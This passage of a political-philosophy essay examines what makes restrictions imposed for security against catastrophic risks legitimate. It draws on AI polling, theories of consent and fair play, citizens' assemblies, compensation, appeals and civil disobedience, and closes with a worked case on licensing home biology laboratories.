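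Polls on AI point to broad support for restrictions. In February 2026, 63 per cent of American adults thought AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). In an autumn poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64 per cent said it was developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026), but few people thought either main party was better at handling the issue.

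Polls differ on whether Americans want to stop AI development. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026), from a progressive news site, describes similar support for a bill that would also ban superintelligence. But the headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 poll, was that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Respondents may have taken a pause "until safety is proven" to mean either a few months' delay or a permanent ban.

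People can also support restrictions without supporting a treaty. In May 2026, Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters whether the United States should coordinate AI rules with other countries or act independently. They split 51 to 49 per cent in favour of coordination. Most of these polls ask about restricting AI companies, whereas Alsan and colleagues asked people about their own rights. Someone who wants to stop OpenAI from training a model may still object to inspectors examining their own computer.

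### What could make a restriction binding?

A duty to obey may rest on actual consent. Locke thought people tacitly consent to a government by living in its territory. David Hume replied in 1748 that a man does not consent to a captain's authority by staying on a ship if someone carried him aboard asleep and he could leave only by jumping into the sea. Voting is a better form of consent, because even those who lose have an equal say. But legislators can consent only to what they know about. If the evidence is secret, some of them must be able to see it, and voters must at least know that the power exists and what it allows.

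In the introduction to *Negative Liberty* (2007), Davis notes that nobody formally asked Americans to trade liberty for security after the 2001 attacks, and warns against mistaking their silence for agreement. Secrecy is a greater obstacle to consent than disagreement among experts. Legislatures often decide uncertain questions, and they can do so fairly if they hear both sides and can change their minds later.

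Other philosophers rely on hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to under fair conditions. Rawls imagined people choosing rules without knowing their own place in society, which here would include whether they would be an attacker's victim or a wrongly accused biologist. Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", so it cannot bind anyone as a promise does. It can still help show whether a rule is fair. People who did not know their place in society might let a government hide the recipe for a virus, but they would be unlikely to let the officials who want a new power be the only judges of the evidence for it. The method is less helpful when experts disagree about the size of the risk. If one group puts the yearly risk of a catastrophe at 1 per cent and another at 0.01 per cent, the same people might reasonably accept a harsh rule on the first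 estimate and reject it on the second.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that people who benefit from others' obedience to a set of rules owe them the same restraint in return. On this principle of fair play, someone who breaks quarantine while the neighbours stay at home takes unfair advantage of them. Robert Nozick gave a counterexample in which neighbours set up a public address system and take turns running it for a day. He thought that someone who had merely enjoyed listening did not owe them a day's work. George Klosko replied that fair play can still apply to things that everyone needs, such as protection from epidemics, if they are worth the effort of providing them and people share the burden fairly. Secrecy makes these conditions hard to check. When experts disagree about whether a programme works, a person who refuses to take part may have an honest reason to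 think it brings no benefit.

The duty not to impose grave risks on others depends on neither consent nor benefit. A drunk driver must stop even if they voted against the drink-driving law. This duty is the best reason for controlling someone who grows dangerous viruses or trains a dangerous AI system, but a poor reason for monitoring the whole population, because most people create no such risk. A government can keep secret how a weapon works, but it must tell people which conduct it forbids so that they can comply. When experts disagree, people who want to take a risk cannot simply rely on the most reassuring expert, because others would suffer the harm. Officials should not always rely on the most alarming one either. They could reasonably require less evidence to stop an irreversible step, such as releasing a modified virus, than to ban a whole field of research for years.

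### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) argues that the public should decide which catastrophic risks to take. It criticises Bostrom's view that permanent technological stagnation would be an existential catastrophe, as extinction would, even if people lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years. Cremer and Kemp think most people would find this strange. Estimating existential risk therefore requires judging what is worth protecting as well as what might happen, and experts have no special authority on what is worth protecting.

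They also argue that a diverse group tends to judge hard problems better than a few similar experts, because its members make different mistakes. This works only if the mistakes really are different. If 101 people vote independently, each with a 55 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time. If a common misconception lowers each person's chance to 45 per cent, that figure falls to about 16 per cent. Alsan and colleagues designed their experiment around one such misconception, the tendency to underestimate exponential growth. Sunstein warned that frightening but unlikely events can mislead people in the other direction.

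Cremer and Kemp's third argument is that voters restrain extreme ideas. Ordinary citizens would almost certainly refuse to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the chance of a vast future civilisation. But voters are less reliable at protecting people they dislike, as the internment of Japanese Americans showed, so their judgement about risk cannot replace courts and individual rights. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge complaints that the public is too cautious about genetically modified crops and nuclear power, but they take this as evidence that people care about catastrophes. A public that is too cautious, however, may also accept unnecessary restrictions.

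Citizens' assemblies, which resemble the randomly chosen panels Dahl suggested, may reduce these errors by giving people time to learn. In 2017 South Korea asked one whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors. At first about 37 per cent of its members wanted to finish them, 28 per cent wanted to stop and the rest were undecided. After about a month of reading, expert presentations and discussion, the 471 people who completed the process voted 59.5 to 40.5 per cent to finish the reactors, and the government did so. A majority also recommended reducing the country's long-term reliance on nuclear power. A public driven mainly by fear might not have separated the decision about two reactors from the wider question of energy policy.

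A citizens' assembly may have little power over the result. In France, 150 citizens worked on climate policy for about nine months in 2019 and 2020 and produced 149 proposals. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but he rejected a few, and the government and parliament weakened many others.

Neither case proves that assemblies choose the right level of risk, because nobody knows what that level is. People who accept an invitation may differ from those who decline, and the organisers can influence the outcome by choosing the experts. An assembly is also too slow to decide whether to quarantine a railway station tonight, but it could help a legislature decide in advance how strong the evidence must be before officials may impose a quarantine, and what they would owe the people they detain.

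### Equal burdens, appeals and refusal

A restriction can be democratic and still be unfair to those who bear it. Waldron raises this concern when he asks whose liberty is restricted for whose security. In 1949 the American judge Robert Jackson wrote that the best practical protection against arbitrary government is to make officials apply to everybody the rules they would impose on a minority. Voters then have to consider what they would accept for themselves. Sometimes the same rule cannot apply to everybody because the danger is concentrated in a few places. For example, everyone who passed through a contaminated station may need to stay in quarantine, while people in other cities do not.

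In such cases, compensation can spread some of the burden. France's highest administrative court applied this idea in the 1923 case of Couitéas, a landowner who had a court order to remove people from his land in Tunisia. The government, fearing serious unrest, refused to enforce the order. The court held that the refusal was lawful but the state had to compensate Couitéas, because he should not bear such an unusual loss alone. Compensation cannot make an unnecessary detention acceptable, and people have a weaker claim to it when they lose only the chance to endanger others.

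People also need a way to contest an order while it still matters, such as the prompt, independent hearings that Dyzenhaus favours. In its 2009 case on British terrorism suspects, the European Court of Human Rights allowed some evidence to stay secret, provided the suspects knew enough about the allegations to give useful instructions to the lawyers who could see the evidence. An innocent person told only that "intelligence shows you are dangerous" has no specific claim to rebut.

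If legal remedies fail, disobedience may be justified. Rawls thought civil disobedience should be public and peaceful, address a serious injustice, and normally follow an honest attempt to use legal means. He also thought those who disobey should accept the legal consequences. Even then, it matters whom their refusal endangers. Someone who escapes from a justified quarantine may spread the disease, even if the protest is sincere. A soldier who refuses to arrest legislators usually creates much less danger and may prevent a coup.

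In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), the political theorist Rahul Sagar argues that an official who leaks classified information should have clear evidence of wrongdoing, avoid disproportionate harm to security and disclose no more than necessary. By these standards, an official could be right to reveal that the government secretly reads everyone's messages, but wrong to publish a method for making a virus. Officials should normally go to an inspector, a judge or a legislative committee first, unless these are involved in the wrongdoing or cannot stop it.

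### A licence for home biology laboratories

Some amateurs do genetic engineering at home, mostly with harmless yeast and bacteria. Germany allows such work only in approved laboratories and can fine offenders up to €50,000. Suppose another country with 20,000 home biology laboratories wanted to require a licence for each. Cameras in every laboratory would also send video to a government agency, and software would scan it for dangerous work.

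Most people would probably support this licensing law because they have no laboratory at home, so a poll would do little to show whether hobbyists should accept it. Because people have a duty not to impose grave risks on others, the state has good reason to license those who grow dangerous pathogens, or who own a machine that makes long strands of DNA and so can avoid the screening of commercial orders, but not a teenager who makes yeast glow. The legislature should therefore exempt work with common harmless organisms and apply the same rules to universities and companies that do equally dangerous work. Otherwise hobbyists could fairly object that they alone were being restricted for everyone's safety.

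The cameras would be much harder to defend. If the software wrongly flagged one laboratory in 1,000 each week and every alarm led to a search, officials would search about 1,040 innocent people's homes a year. If the errors were independent, each hobbyist would have about a 23 per cent chance of at least one mistaken search within five years. People who did not know whether they would be hobbyists or victims of an epidemic might prefer a tamper-proof record in each DNA machine, with software that alerted the agency only to dangerous sequences. An inspector could visit licensed laboratories once a year by appointment. If an owner refused, the inspector would need a warrant, as American housing inspectors have needed since a 1967 Supreme Court ruling.

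If biologists disagree about whether amateurs have the skill to make a dangerous virus, a legislature could make any restrictions expire after five years and require an independent report before renewing them. A citizens' assembly could help decide which organisms should need a licence. Its members should hear from hobbyists as well as biosecurity officials.

The right to contest an order would matter a great deal, because a home laboratory can look sinister to someone who does not understand it. In 2004 the artist Steve Kurtz called the emergency services in Buffalo, New York, when his wife died in her sleep. Police noticed his laboratory equipment, and the FBI investigated him for bioterrorism. His bacteria were harmless, but prosecutors charged him with fraud over how he had obtained them, and a judge did not dismiss the case until 2008. Under a fair licensing law, officials could close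 a suspicious laboratory at once, but they would have to give written reasons within a day or two and justify the closure to a judge within a week. If they were wrong, the state would pay for ruined work. It would also pay for the recording devices and buy back any lawful equipment that it later banned, but it would not compensate people for being forbidden to grow deadly viruses.

If the legislature insisted on the cameras, a hobbyist working only with yeast could refuse to install one, say so publicly, invite an inspector in and accept the fine. That could be justified civil disobedience, because it would put nobody else at risk. Someone who hid a dangerous virus from inspectors could not use that justification. An agency employee who discovered that colleagues were using the video to watch political activists should report it to a judge or legislators and, if they did nothing, could justifiably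 tell a journalist. The employee should leave out the hobbyists' addresses and anything that would help someone make a weapon.
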